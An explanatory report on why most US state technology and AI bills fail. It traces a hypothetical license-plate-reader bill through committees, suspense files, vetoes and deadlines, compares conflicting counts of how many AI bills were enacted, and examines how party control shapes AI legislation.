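# Why most state technology bills fail and which ones become law

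## What must happen before a state bill becomes law?

A bill is a written proposal to add, change or repeal a law. Each of the fifty US state legislatures considers its own bills, and many now deal with technology: police surveillance, biometrics (body measurements that identify a person, such as a face scan or fingerprint), the sale of personal data, and artificial intelligence. Most of these bills never become law, though state bills in general rarely lose a vote. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that tracks California's legislature, found that lawmakers there mostly shelve the bills they do not want, and those bills expire after missing a deadline. To explain why a bill failed, it helps to know who controlled each step and what that person could do without a public vote.

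### Why states can act when Congress has not

A state legislature can regulate a new technology, such as a new kind of camera or software, as soon as it has the votes. It does not need permission from Congress, because the Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the states a general power to make laws for the people within their borders.

The main federal limit on that freedom is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) traces the doctrine to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or a court can find that a federal statute does so by implication. For example, a federal privacy act that barred states from enforcing their own privacy rules would make existing state privacy laws unenforceable. Courts have often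 presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless that purpose was "clear and manifest", according to a summary quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Preemption*. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and since 2016 it has not applied it where a statute contains explicit preemptive language.

On many technology questions, there is little federal law that could override a state's. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as EPIC's *Enforcement of Privacy Laws* notes, so the Federal Trade Commission fills some of the gaps with general powers that date from 1914 and 1938. *Preemption and Privacy Law* (Linebaugh, 2025) describes past bills in Congress that would have kept most state privacy laws, others that would have preempted most of them, and some that combined general preemption with a detailed list of exceptions. Such bills don't bind states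 unless Congress passes them. States can also preempt their own cities, for instance by forbidding them to set local rules on police cameras.

### From an idea to a numbered bill

Suppose a state representative wants police departments to delete the records of automated license plate readers after thirty days. These camera systems record the plate, time and location of each passing vehicle in a searchable database. The idea may be her own, or it may come from constituents, lobbyists or local governments, according to the Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel (2014), which drafts that state's bills.

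Sometimes an outside group supplies the text as well. A model bill is a template written by an interest group, company or legislators' association for use in many states. A trade association might circulate a complete privacy act with a blank for the state's name. Other groups publish looser guidance. For example, the Institute for Legal Reform's *Privacy Policymaking Report Liability and Enforcement Recommendations for States* (2020) is a business group's list of provisions for state privacy laws, including a chance for companies to fix a violation before anyone takes them to court.

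The same list includes a recommendation that only the state attorney general enforce the law. The alternative is a private right of action, which also lets individuals sue. The R Street Institute's *Limiting a Private Right of Action* points out that California's privacy law lets individuals sue only over a data breach. The representative chooses a broader right that lets any driver sue a department that keeps the records too long.

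A staff attorney now writes the bill. In Utah, the attorneys take requests in the order they arrive, although each legislator can mark three as priorities. The bill can fail at this stage without a vote if the sponsor loses interest or the draft misses the filing deadline. Some legislatures also limit how many bills a member may introduce, so a sponsor who has reached the limit has to drop one bill to introduce another. Unusually, a bill on any subject other than the budget needs a two-thirds vote just to be introduced in Wyoming's short budget sessions, according to the Wyoming Wildlife Federation's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (2021).

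### Committees

Introduction is a formality in which a clerk reads out the bill's number and title. The bill then typically goes to a rules committee or the chamber's presiding officer, who decides which subject committee will examine it. In Utah, the rules committee can stop a bill by not assigning it to a subject committee (Monson, 2022, *Civics of the Utah State Legislature part 3*). This requires no recorded vote on the bill.

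If the license plate bill gets past referral, it reaches a policy committee, probably one on public safety or the courts. The chair sets the agenda, and in most states a chair who dislikes the bill can leave it off, so it dies without a hearing. Political scientists call this negative agenda control, the power to decide an outcome by keeping a question from coming up. Defenders point out that legislatures receive far more bills than they can examine, and that leaders can save time for those with support. The practice also spares members from voting against something their constituents like.

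Some states limit a committee's power to block a bill. CSG Midwest's *Do any Midwestern states require that all bills receive a legislative hearing* (2023) describes the strongest rule in its region, North Dakota's, under which every bill gets a hearing and then goes to the full chamber even if the committee recommends against it. Nebraska guarantees a hearing for nearly every bill but lets the committee kill it afterward. In South Dakota, one-third of a chamber's members can force a stalled bill out of committee. Massachusetts also requires hearings, but a committee there faces no penalty for ignoring the rule, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Volume of Drafting Requests and State Workflow Processes* (2024). Peverill Squire, a political scientist who studies legislatures, told CalMatters that mandatory hearings slow the process down and may not produce much transparency,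 since leaders have other ways to avoid a thorough debate.

When the committee hears the license plate bill, the sponsor presents it and the public can usually comment. The members may pass it, amend it, replace its text with a substitute, or hold it, which means taking no action. Holding a bill doesn't require a vote against it. If a California committee does vote, passing the bill requires a majority of the committee's whole membership, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

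If the state police must rebuild a database to delete records, the bill will cost money and may also have to pass a fiscal committee. In California, each chamber's appropriations committee puts costly bills on a list called the suspense file, then decides all at once which to release and which to hold. The chairs typically give no public reasons, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. Utah has a lighter procedure, in which a legislative fiscal analyst attaches a cost estimate to the bill.

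### The floor and the second chamber

A bill that leaves committee is ready for floor action, meaning consideration by the full chamber. Party leaders usually control the schedule and can let a bill wait until time runs out. If they call it up, members debate it and vote by name. Defeat at this stage is the most likely to leave a public record of who opposed the bill, and leaders try to prevent such defeats. Mike Gatto, a former California assemblyman, told CalMatters that some speakers made authors prove they had the votes before a bill could be heard. He said a failed floor vote would humiliate the author and, to some degree, the speaker.

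To pass, a bill often needs votes from a majority of all members, not just of those present. The license plate bill would need 41 votes in California's 80-member Assembly, however many members were absent. A new tax in California, or a law that takes effect immediately, needs two-thirds.

After passing one chamber, the bill starts again in the other, with new committees and a new floor vote. In Utah, the bill's sponsor must first find a member of the second chamber to sponsor it there. Nebraska has only one chamber, so its bills skip this stage.

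Sponsors can save time with a companion bill, an identical bill that an ally introduces in the other chamber. Both versions then move through committees at the same time, and the legislature needs to pass only one. In the June 11 transcript of the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), for example, a senator moves to take an Assembly bill out of committee and substitute it for the identical Senate bill, which is waiting for its final vote.

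Both chambers must pass exactly the same text. If the senate amends a house bill, for example by changing thirty days to ninety, the bill returns to the house, which can accept the change in a vote called concurrence. If the house refuses and the senate insists, leaders may appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. In California and Utah, the committee has three members from each chamber. The bill can die if the committee members fail to agree, even though majorities in both chambers have already voted for some version of it. Fukumoto (2023), in *Bills That Die One Year Rarely Pass the Next*, describes this as a common way for bills to die in Hawaii.

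### The governor

The governor can sign the license plate bill, veto it, or do nothing. In most states, a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing, but in a minority of states, inaction after the legislature has adjourned kills the bill, which is called a pocket veto. A few governors can also send a bill back with their own changes, a power that the Pew Center on the States' *Govs Enjoy Quirky Veto Power* calls the "amendatory" veto. The more familiar line-item veto strikes out single items in spending bills, so a governor could not use it to remove one sentence from the license plate bill.

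Legislators in all fifty states can override a veto. Most states require two-thirds of each chamber, some require three-fifths, and a few, including Kentucky and Tennessee, require only a simple majority. Ballotpedia's *Veto overrides in state legislatures* notes that some states calculate the fraction from all elected members and others from only those present. Many governors act on bills after the legislature has gone home. Idaho's legislature cannot override a veto issued then, and Utah's can do so only if two-thirds of each chamber first agree to come back.

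A governor may veto a bill even when the same party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, which is called a trifecta. A trifecta gives the party more power to advance its agenda, according to ABC News' *Democrats, Republicans seek 'trifectas' in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The other party can't block a bill on its own, but the governor may still disagree with the legislature. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, found that governors in several trifecta states were among the most frequent users of the veto in the 2025–2026 sessions.

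Governors can also bargain over a bill that has already passed. In New York, the resulting change is called a chapter amendment. Suppose the governor thinks detectives need the records for 180 days. She offers to sign the thirty-day bill if the legislature promises to pass a second bill in the next session changing the limit to 180. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from the government reform group Reinvent Albany, explains that the talks are closed to the public and the promise is informal. The thirty-day rule is the law until the governor signs the second bill.

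Sponsors often accept the governor's changes because the alternative is usually a veto, and a former New York assemblyman called an override "the nuclear option" (Bragg and Mellins, 2024). Accepting also lets sponsors announce a new law and return for the rest later. But *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, the same 2024 article, reports that advocates worry about this approach because they find it hard to rebuild enthusiasm for the parts the governor removed.

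### What can happen after the signature

After enactment, the legislature can still delay a law by moving its start date, sometimes when the law is already in force. *New York Enacts Chapter Amendment*, a note for employers from the law firm Littler, describes a change from "effective immediately" to a date one year after enactment. The legislature can also narrow a law, as in the 180-day example, or repeal it. Each of these changes takes another bill, as *How a Bill Becomes Law in California* (Micheli, 2023) explains for that state, so its supporters face the same committees and floor votes. Courts can also block a law, on preemption or other grounds.

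### Deadlines, and two very different legislatures

The steps above are similar in most states, but the time available for them varies. Many legislatures set a crossover deadline during the session, the date by which a bill must have passed its first chamber. A bill that misses this deadline usually fails, at least for that year.

In legislatures with two-year sessions, a carryover rule lets an unfinished bill continue into the second year, often from the committee or calendar where it stopped. In states without carryover, the sponsor has to start over with a new bill. Carryover helps less than sponsors tend to suggest, however. Fukumoto writes that only a handful of Hawaii's carried-over bills eventually pass.

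California and Utah are near opposite ends of the range. California has a full-time legislature whose two-year session opens on the first Monday in December of even-numbered years. The next begins on December 7, 2026. According to MultiState's session calendar, California lawmakers met from January 5 to September 1 in 2026, could introduce bills until February 20, and had until May 29 to move them to the second chamber. Unfinished bills from 2025 could continue in 2026 if they passed their first chamber by January 31, a deadline the state constitution sets for all first-year bills, according to *What About 2-year Bills?* (Micheli, 2025).

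Utah's regular session lasts 45 days, and unfinished bills do not carry over to the next one. The 2026 session ran from January 20 to March 6, with an introduction deadline of January 30 and a crossover deadline of March 3, three days before the end. In the last days, each chamber considers only bills from the other chamber, whose rules committee chooses which ones and in what order. A license plate bill in the middle of that list can die because the session ends before anyone reaches it.

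A short session can also help a bill. Monson notes that some Utah bills become law after a committee hearing in only one chamber, because there is no time for a second. In California, the same bill would have months for negotiation, but it would normally face a policy committee and an appropriations committee in each chamber. Opponents could use those months to lobby all four committees.

### What it means for a bill to die

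A bill can "die" in several ways. The license plate bill might never get a hearing, or a committee might hear it and then hold it. It might have enough support but expire when the session ends. It might also lose a vote or be vetoed. The first three outcomes can look almost identical in the official history because the entries just stop, but the lack of a hearing may reflect one chair's decision, while expiring at the end of the session may reflect only a crowded calendar.

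Deadlines have exceptions too. Iowa exempts its appropriations and tax committees from its main deadlines, and MultiState says legislators there keep bills alive by sending them to those committees. Washington exempts bills that leaders certify as necessary for the budget.

Absorption, in which lawmakers copy a bill's contents into another bill, is the hardest ending to classify. If the thirty-day rule passes as one section of a larger policing act, the policy becomes law even though the original bill dies. Conversely, a committee can replace a bill's whole text, so that it passes under its old number without the provision its sponsor wanted. Sponsors also withdraw their own bills, sometimes because colleagues have told them privately that the bill lacks the votes. The public history then records the withdrawal but not the opposition that caused it.

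## How many technology bills fail, and at what stage?

Most state bills fail, usually before the full chamber considers them. The broadest evidence covers all bills, not only those on technology. Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, collected the records of about one million bills from the legislative websites of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. In the average state, 41% of bills received floor action and over 30% became law.

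Out of 100 bills in a typical state, about 59 never reach the floor. Roughly ten more fail later, in the second chamber, in talks between the chambers or at the governor's desk. The figure of ten is approximate because Eidelman and colleagues mention the enactment rate only in passing and don't break it down by state. Bills fail more often in Congress. About 13% of the federal bills in the same dataset received floor action, and less than 5% of federal legislation becomes law.

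The state average conceals large differences. Fewer than 15% of bills reached the floor in New Jersey and Massachusetts, against 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. Much of the gap between New Jersey and Colorado comes from the number of bills introduced, rather than from leaders' reluctance to hold votes. New Jersey's legislators introduced about 7,500 bills per session and took up about 860 of them, while Colorado's introduced fewer than 600 and took up about 440. New Jersey's sessions last two years, so the two legislatures may have taken up similar numbers of bills per year, but New Jersey's came from a much larger pool.

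The 41% figure also gives every state equal weight, so Wyoming counts as much as New York. Pooling all the bills gives a lower figure of roughly 36%, or about 360,000 of one million, because floor action is less common in several of the busiest legislatures. New York, Illinois, New Jersey and Massachusetts supplied about a quarter of the bills in the dataset, and their floor rates ranged from 12% to 26%. The choice of weighting matters even more for bills on artificial intelligence.

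Eidelman and colleagues counted a bill as reaching the floor if it passed its first chamber or had a recorded floor vote there. They counted a bill as a failure if a committee approved it but the full chamber never took it up. The 59 bills therefore include some that cleared committee, although most probably failed there.

### Can anyone predict which bills reach the floor?

Eidelman and colleagues studied how well they could predict whether a bill would reach the floor, using only information available at or soon after its introduction. They trained statistical models on past bills, with separate models for each chamber in each state because procedures differ so much. They tested the models on bills left out of the training data.

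Any such test needs a baseline, since outcomes are easy to predict in a legislature where nearly all bills fail. Predicting that every New Jersey bill will fail is right 88% of the time. In Colorado, where most bills succeed, the equivalent guess is that every bill will succeed. Averaged across the states, guessing each state's more common outcome is right 68% of the time.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy |
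|---|---|
| None (guess the state's more common outcome) | 68% |
| Title and short description | 73% |
| Sponsors | 76% |
| Committee and bill data | 81% |
| Committee and bill data, plus sponsors | 85% |
| All of the above | 86% |

The sponsor information included each legislator's party, the number of sponsors and a score for how often their past bills had advanced. The committee and bill data included which committee received the bill, how often that committee had sent bills onward, whether the sponsors sat on it, and whether the bill had a companion in the other chamber. Given one bill that reached the floor and one that did not, the models that combined all the data assigned the higher probability to the bill that reached the floor about 85% of the time.

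A forecaster would therefore learn more about the representative's license plate bill from its committee assignment than from the words "license plate" in its title. Knowing whether a sponsor belongs to the committee helps too. In the models that used committee and bill data, this was typically among the ten most useful pieces of information, and it accounted for over 10% of the models' explanatory power in Delaware, Connecticut, Maine and South Dakota.

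This is good evidence that much of the sorting happens in committee, but it doesn't show that committees stop bills that would otherwise have passed. If the public safety committee approves few of its bills, its members may be hostile to new rules for the police, or the presiding officer may send them bills that leaders have already decided to stop. The committee's record would predict failure equally well in both cases. Similarly, a sponsor who sits on the committee may win over colleagues there, or may have joined it because she already knew the subject and writes better bills. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare similar bills that went to different committees for reasons unrelated to their chances of passing.

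The results can also understate how much a bill's subject matters. Adding the text to all the other information improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, but a bill's subject largely determines which committee receives it, so the committee data already contains some of that information. The models also used only titles and descriptions, which averaged fewer than 20 words each, while the bills themselves averaged 11,000 words. The models could not distinguish a license plate bill with a thirty-day limit from one with a five-year limit unless the description mentioned the limit.

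When Eidelman and colleagues added events after introduction, such as amendments and committee votes, accuracy rose to 94%, as expected, since a bill that has won a committee vote is closer to the floor. They did not report separate results for technology bills, and their data ends before most of the AI bills discussed below.

### California's suspense file

California's suspense file is an example of how a bill can stop advancing without anyone learning why. The state's appropriations committees place a bill there when its estimated cost passes a set threshold. They may amend a bill before releasing it, and a bill they hold normally goes no further that year.

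A reasonable argument for deciding on the whole list at once is that approving costly bills one at a time could use up the money before members had seen the later ones. Considering them together lets the committee choose the bills it thinks the state should pay for. However, the committee can also hold a bill for reasons other than cost. The public record would look the same whether the license plate bill stayed on suspense because of the price of rebuilding the state police database, because police groups objected, or because leaders wanted to spare their members a difficult floor vote.

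Technology bills are probably more exposed to this process than many others because they often give a state agency new work, such as writing technical rules, reviewing reports from companies or replacing its own software. A sponsor can sometimes lower the cost estimate by removing the agency's role and letting individuals sue instead, but that is likely to bring more opposition from business.

A costly bill can be sent to the suspense file twice, once in each chamber, and the floor-action data covers only the first time. In that data, 59% of California's bills reach the floor, which is a fairly high rate. But a bill that passes the Assembly and then stops on the Senate's suspense file still counts as having reached the floor, so many of these bills could still fail late. The national AI tallies don't show where bills fail either, because they count only introductions and enactments. Finding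 out how many technology bills end on suspense would require checking each California bill against the results of both chambers' suspense hearings.

### Why the AI counts disagree

An enactment rate is the number of bills enacted divided by the number introduced. Organizations that track AI legislation disagree about both numbers.

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports that states enacted 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, or 12%. The year before, they enacted 99 of 634, or 16%. The success rate fell because the number of bills nearly doubled while the number of new laws rose by almost half, so the lower rate does not mean that states became less active on AI.

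A Vanderbilt University database gives a much higher enactment rate for the same year. Winters and Weiland (2025) used it in *Debunking The Deregulators* to argue that states were not producing an unmanageable mass of AI rules. As of August 11, it held 1,065 bills, of which governors had signed 219, or 21%. Vanderbilt had by then counted fewer bills than MultiState did for the full year but 75 more laws, so the two organizations must have defined AI legislation differently.

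The definition of an AI bill can be very broad. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* describes a category that includes study groups, budget items for AI education, autonomous vehicles and facial recognition. If a state passes a budget with one paragraph funding an AI course, one tracker might count it as an AI law and another might not. Budgets have to pass in some form, so including them tends to raise the passage rate.

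Other trackers try to isolate the bills that would affect companies. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, counted 210 bills that could affect private AI development or use. It left out bills that only mention AI in passing, updates to criminal law, and bills on several subjects, such as elections, that rarely create duties for AI companies. By October, governors had signed eleven of the 210, or about 5%, and had yet to act on nine more. If they signed all nine, the share would rise to a little over 9%.

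Even this careful count is inconsistent. Gluck and colleagues report a total of twenty laws, but their success rates for categories of bills that regulate industry, which range from 15% to 26%, would produce nearly thirty. The overall figure is safer to use because the report lists the numbers behind it.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has a narrower list of bills that apply generally to private organizations, so it would exclude a rule for therapists who use chatbots. Winters and Weiland found that 6 of the 56 bills on it, or 11%, had passed by July 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staff, tracked 589 private-sector AI bills that year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). State legislators therefore introduced 56, 210 or 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, depending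 on the definition.

The passage rate also depends on what counts as passing. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, uses NCSL's records to count 888 AI proposals from 2019 to 2024. Legislatures approved 142, or 16%. Fifteen of these were "adopted" rather than enacted. Legislatures generally use that term for resolutions, which usually express a view or set up a study without changing the law. Without them, the rate is 14%.

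Some organizations count only the laws. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) for New York University's Center on Technology Policy, found 159 AI laws in 2025. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* reports that NCSL counted about 100 measures that year, from over 1,000 bills. Depending on the source, the number of AI laws enacted in 2025 could be about 100, 144, 159 or at least 219.

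The most recent figures, for 2026, come from *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), a review published in late November that attributes to NCSL a count of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted. That is 18%, well above the roughly 10% that NCSL's earlier figures imply for 2025. The number of bills introduced is plausible, since *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (Engine, 2026), from a group that represents startups, also reports more than 1,500, in 45 states.

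The apparent jump in laws is harder to believe. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and fewer states had enacted any. These two counts come from the same center, so they are more comparable than totals from different organizations. The number of laws could have nearly tripled over the full year only if states had enacted an extraordinary number in the second half of 2026, after most legislatures had adjourned. More likely, NCSL's two totals cover different parts of the year or different kinds of measures.

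| Source of the count | Period | Bills introduced | Bills enacted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, in Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn | 2019–2024 | 888 | 127 | 14% |
| MultiState | 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | 2025, to August | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| Gluck and colleagues (bills affecting private firms) | 2025, to October | 210 | 20, including 9 unsigned | 9–10% |
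| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland (general private-sector bills) | 2025, to July | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| NCSL, in Niparko | 2026, to November | 1,539 | 280 | 18% |

### Bills that are not really separate, or not really dead

Companion bills, which are common in New York, also make these counts overstate how often proposals fail. According to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState counts a New York bill and its companion as two bills when legislators introduce them but as one law when the proposal passes. Even if New York passed every AI proposal that had a companion, its success rate on those proposals would be only 50%.

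Failure counts can also include bills that are still pending. MultiState found that 23 of the 44 states entering the second year of a two-year session in 2026 let bills carry over from 2025. A bill pending in one of those states at the end of December would be counted among 2025's unsuccessful bills, although it could still become law in 2026. Winters and Weiland similarly count all 846 unsigned bills in the Vanderbilt database as failures, even though some legislatures, including California's, were still in session when the data ended. Gluck and colleagues describe a large wave of AI laws in California late in the year.

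Some bills also had little chance of passing from the start. In even-numbered years, New Mexico's regular session lasts at most 30 days and is mostly for the budget. Niparko explains that legislators can consider other bills only if the governor requests the subject or vetoed the bill after the previous session. Members still filed several AI and digital-rights bills in 2026, including one on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI). The legislature postponed that bill indefinitely. A national count would normally treat such a bill the same as one that a committee had debated and rejected.

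### How the mix of states changes the rate

AI bills are spread unevenly across the country, and floor rates vary by state, so where the bills are introduced affects the national rate even if no legislature treats them differently from other bills. Eidelman and colleagues found floor rates of about 26% in New York, 13% in Massachusetts, and 75% in both Colorado and Arkansas.

If legislators in these four states introduced 100 ordinary bills, 25 in each state, we'd expect about 47 to reach the floor at the usual rates, with about 6 in New York, 3 in Massachusetts and 19 in each of the other two.

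Suppose 100 AI bills were introduced, 40 each in New York and Massachusetts and 10 each in Colorado and Arkansas. If each legislature treated them like its other bills, about 10 would reach the floor in New York, 5 in Massachusetts, and 7 or 8 in each of the other two states, for a total of about 31.

| State | Floor rate | Ordinary bills | Expected on floor | AI bills | Expected on floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
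| New York | 26% | 25 | 6.5 | 40 | 10.4 |
| Massachusetts | 13% | 25 | 3.3 | 40 | 5.2 |
| Colorado | 75% | 25 | 18.8 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Arkansas | 75% | 25 | 18.8 | 10 | 7.5 |
| All four | | 100 | about 47 | 100 | about 31 |

In this example, AI bills were not much less likely to reach the floor in any of the four states, even though the totals alone suggest that they were.

The actual distribution of AI bills is less extreme, but it has the same effect. In the data from Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, New York introduced 128 of the country's 888 AI proposals and approved 3. Without New York, the national approval rate rises from 16% to 18%. Massachusetts also introduced more AI bills than the average state. South Dakota approved both AI bills it considered from 2019 to 2024, but two bills barely affect the national rate.

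A fair national comparison would account for differences in how often states enact bills. A researcher would multiply each state's number of AI bills by the share of all bills that the state enacts, then add the results to estimate how many AI laws to expect if AI bills passed as often as other bills. If states actually enacted far fewer, the difference might be due to the AI bills themselves or the opposition to them. The national totals of 1,208 AI bills and 144 laws are not enough for this calculation, which also needs each state's enactment rate for the same years, calculated under the same rules for companion bills and resolutions.

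### Do AI bills fail more often than other bills?

Whether AI bills fail more often than other state bills seems to depend on which overall enactment rate we use. MultiState puts the rate for AI bills at 16% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Eidelman and colleagues put the rate for all state bills at over 30%, which would make AI bills about half as likely to become law, or less. MultiState puts the overall rate at less than 15%, which would make its AI figures unremarkable.

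These two benchmarks may be closer than they appear. Eidelman and colleagues write that states consider over 100,000 bills a year, while Winters and Weiland count nearly 250,000 in a recent legislative year. Thirty percent of 100,000 is 30,000 laws, and 15% of 250,000 is 37,500. Both benchmarks may therefore describe roughly the same number of laws, and the larger count of bills may include more companions, carried-over bills or resolutions. This rough calculation suggests that the total for all bills, like the total for AI bills, depends on what is counted as a bill.

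MultiState's rate for all bills is the better benchmark for its AI counts, since a single firm is more likely to have counted both in similar ways. The comparison is still uncertain because MultiState does not explain how it calculated that rate, and the mix of states may differ. But it gives little reason to think that AI bills in general are unusually likely to fail.

The case is somewhat stronger for bills that would regulate companies. The two narrower counts give passage rates of about 9% and 11%, lower than most of the figures for all AI bills. The numbers are small, though, and two more passed bills on the IAPP's list would have raised its rate from 11% to 14%.

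Comparing these proposals with all state bills is also a little unfair, because the full set includes budgets, technical corrections and other bills that almost nobody opposes. Eidelman and colleagues looked at the wording of bills in several states and found that budget and procedural phrases were among those most associated with reaching the floor, while tax phrases were often among the least. A more useful comparison for AI regulation would be other bills that put new duties on an organized industry, such as rules for insurers or landlords. AI bills might be quite typical of that group.

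AI bills seem to fail at about the same stage as other technology bills. Gluck and colleagues followed about two dozen 2025 bills on "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or lending. Nineteen never moved past introduction, and only five advanced beyond one chamber. According to MultiState, a Virginia bill of this type went furthest, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's Senate passed a broad AI bill after removing most of its original requirements, but it did not become law. Lobbying and vetoes receive most of the attention because they are easier to see in these late cases, but a typical bill in this group never got that far.

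### What about surveillance and privacy bills?

Even a rough enactment rate is harder to calculate for surveillance and privacy bills from the available totals. Babwah Brennen and colleagues counted 345 state technology laws in 2025, across eight subjects that include privacy, but they did not count the bills that failed. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Halfway Through 2026* (2026) reports well over 2,000 technology bills in the 2026 legislative cycle. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 17%, but that figure means very little because the laws and bills come from different years and the two organizations may define technology differently.

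The AI tallies can't fill this gap. MultiState counts facial recognition as an AI subject, so its totals include some surveillance bills, but they might not include a bill on how long police may keep license plate records. In the Future of Privacy Forum's count, less than 1% of bills were mainly about biometrics and less than 2% were mainly about privacy. Those shares are low partly because of what the researchers were looking for, and they don't mean that legislators had lost interest in either subject.

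Surveillance bills are also hard to find by keyword search. A limit on license plate readers may appear in a bill about motor vehicle records, and a rule on police drones may be one section of a budget. A reliable count would require reading the bills in each state and separating those that restrict surveillance from those that fund more of it. Otherwise, a state that bought hundreds of new cameras could appear to have a high success rate on surveillance legislation.

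## How much does party control explain?

Party can affect who introduces a bill, how legislators vote on it, and whether it becomes law. Democrats introduce about two-thirds of state AI bills, and they are more likely than Republicans to vote for the ones that protect consumers. But party is a weak guide to whether a state will pass any AI law. It is a much better guide to which states have passed new rules on police conduct.

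Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied all three questions. They took 181 AI bills from NCSL's records for 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They found 32 final votes in LegiScan, a database of state bills, with over 1,700 individual votes by legislators. The data ends in August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so it describes a period when few legislators had strong views on AI.

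### Who introduces AI bills

By late June 2025, Democrats had introduced 173 of that year's 260 state AI measures and Republicans 84, and only three were bipartisan, according to *How different states are approaching AI*, a Brookings Institution analysis by Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025). Republicans hold more state legislative seats, so the gap is wider per legislator. If Democrats hold about 45% of the seats, they introduced roughly two and a half times as many AI bills per legislator as Republicans did.

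Some of that gap probably has little to do with AI. Many Democratic legislators serve in states like New York, where members introduce a lot of bills on every subject. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that the most AI bills came from Democratic-leaning states with young populations and from high-income states with Democratic governors. New York, California, Illinois and New Jersey fit both descriptions. But the study counted AI bills without comparing them to the total number of bills in each state, so it could not tell whether these states were especially interested in AI or just introduced more bills in general.

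Democratic legislatures also tend to have more staff, longer sessions and higher pay, which political scientists call legislative professionalism. Among the 43 states compared in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025), Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures and Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. But more professional legislatures do not always have more AI bills. Texas's Republican legislature ranked 24th in professionalism but 7th in the number of AI bills in 2023 and 2024, while New Jersey's Democratic legislature ranked 6th in professionalism and 13th in AI bills.

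Parinandi and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a statistical model of which legislatures introduced AI bills. States that had voted for Donald Trump were less likely to introduce them, after accounting for income, education and professionalism. Democratic control of the state government made no clear difference.

### How members vote

To measure party conflict, Parinandi and colleagues scored each final vote by how differently Democrats and Republicans had voted. AI votes scored low at first, but by the last year of the data the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on all subjects. There were 32 AI votes over four years, so one or two party-line votes could change a year's average a lot. The formula printed in the article would give a perfect party-line vote a score of zero, which is presumably a misprint, since the usual version gives such a vote the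 highest score.

The researchers then had two people read the bills and separate those that protected consumers from the rest. A Colorado bill on how government agencies use facial recognition counted as consumer protection, but a Utah bill creating an AI partnership between universities and companies did not.

Party mattered mainly for the consumer-protection bills. A Democrat had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting for one, compared with 84% for a Republican. Conservative members of either party were also less likely to support these bills. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology clearly predicted the vote.

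A 16-percentage-point gap is large for a statistical study, but it would rarely defeat a bill. In a chamber of 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats, about 50 Republicans and all 40 Democrats would vote yes at the estimated rates, and the bill would pass with about 90 votes.

The final votes probably understate how much the parties disagree about AI, because the bills with the most Republican opposition may never have reached a final vote. So a Republican chamber wouldn't necessarily pass 90% of the consumer-protection bills its members introduce.

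The 1,700 votes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because members of the same party often vote together. Fifty Republicans voting for one popular bill tell us little more than ten would. The number of bills, 32, is a better measure of the sample size, and only some of those bills dealt with consumer protection.

### What makes an AI bill partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why some early AI bills divided the parties and others did not. They combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

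A survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 received 129 responses. About 65% of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Majorities of respondents from both parties also called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But the parties disagreed about what the government should do. About 67% of the Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans, most of whom wanted lighter oversight or none. About 51% of the Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of the Republicans.

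These percentages are rough. Only about 2% of legislators responded, none of them from California or Texas, and the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. Democrats made up a third of the sample, or about 43 people, so one person's answer could move the Democratic figure by more than two percentage points.

The case studies show how the same disagreements appeared in actual bills.

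| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019, on software that rates the risk of releasing defendants before trial | Public access to records about how the software works | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019, on AI review of job interview videos | Notice to applicants, and their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021, amending the 2019 law | Reports to the state on applicants' race, if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some Republicans opposed |
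| Colorado, 2021, on insurance pricing | Insurers' own tests for discrimination, and reports on the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022, on facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and schools, with interim rules | Support from Democrats and some Republicans |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a bill partisan: how its supporters describe the problem, what the bill requires, who lobbies for or against it, and which existing policy area it seems to belong to.

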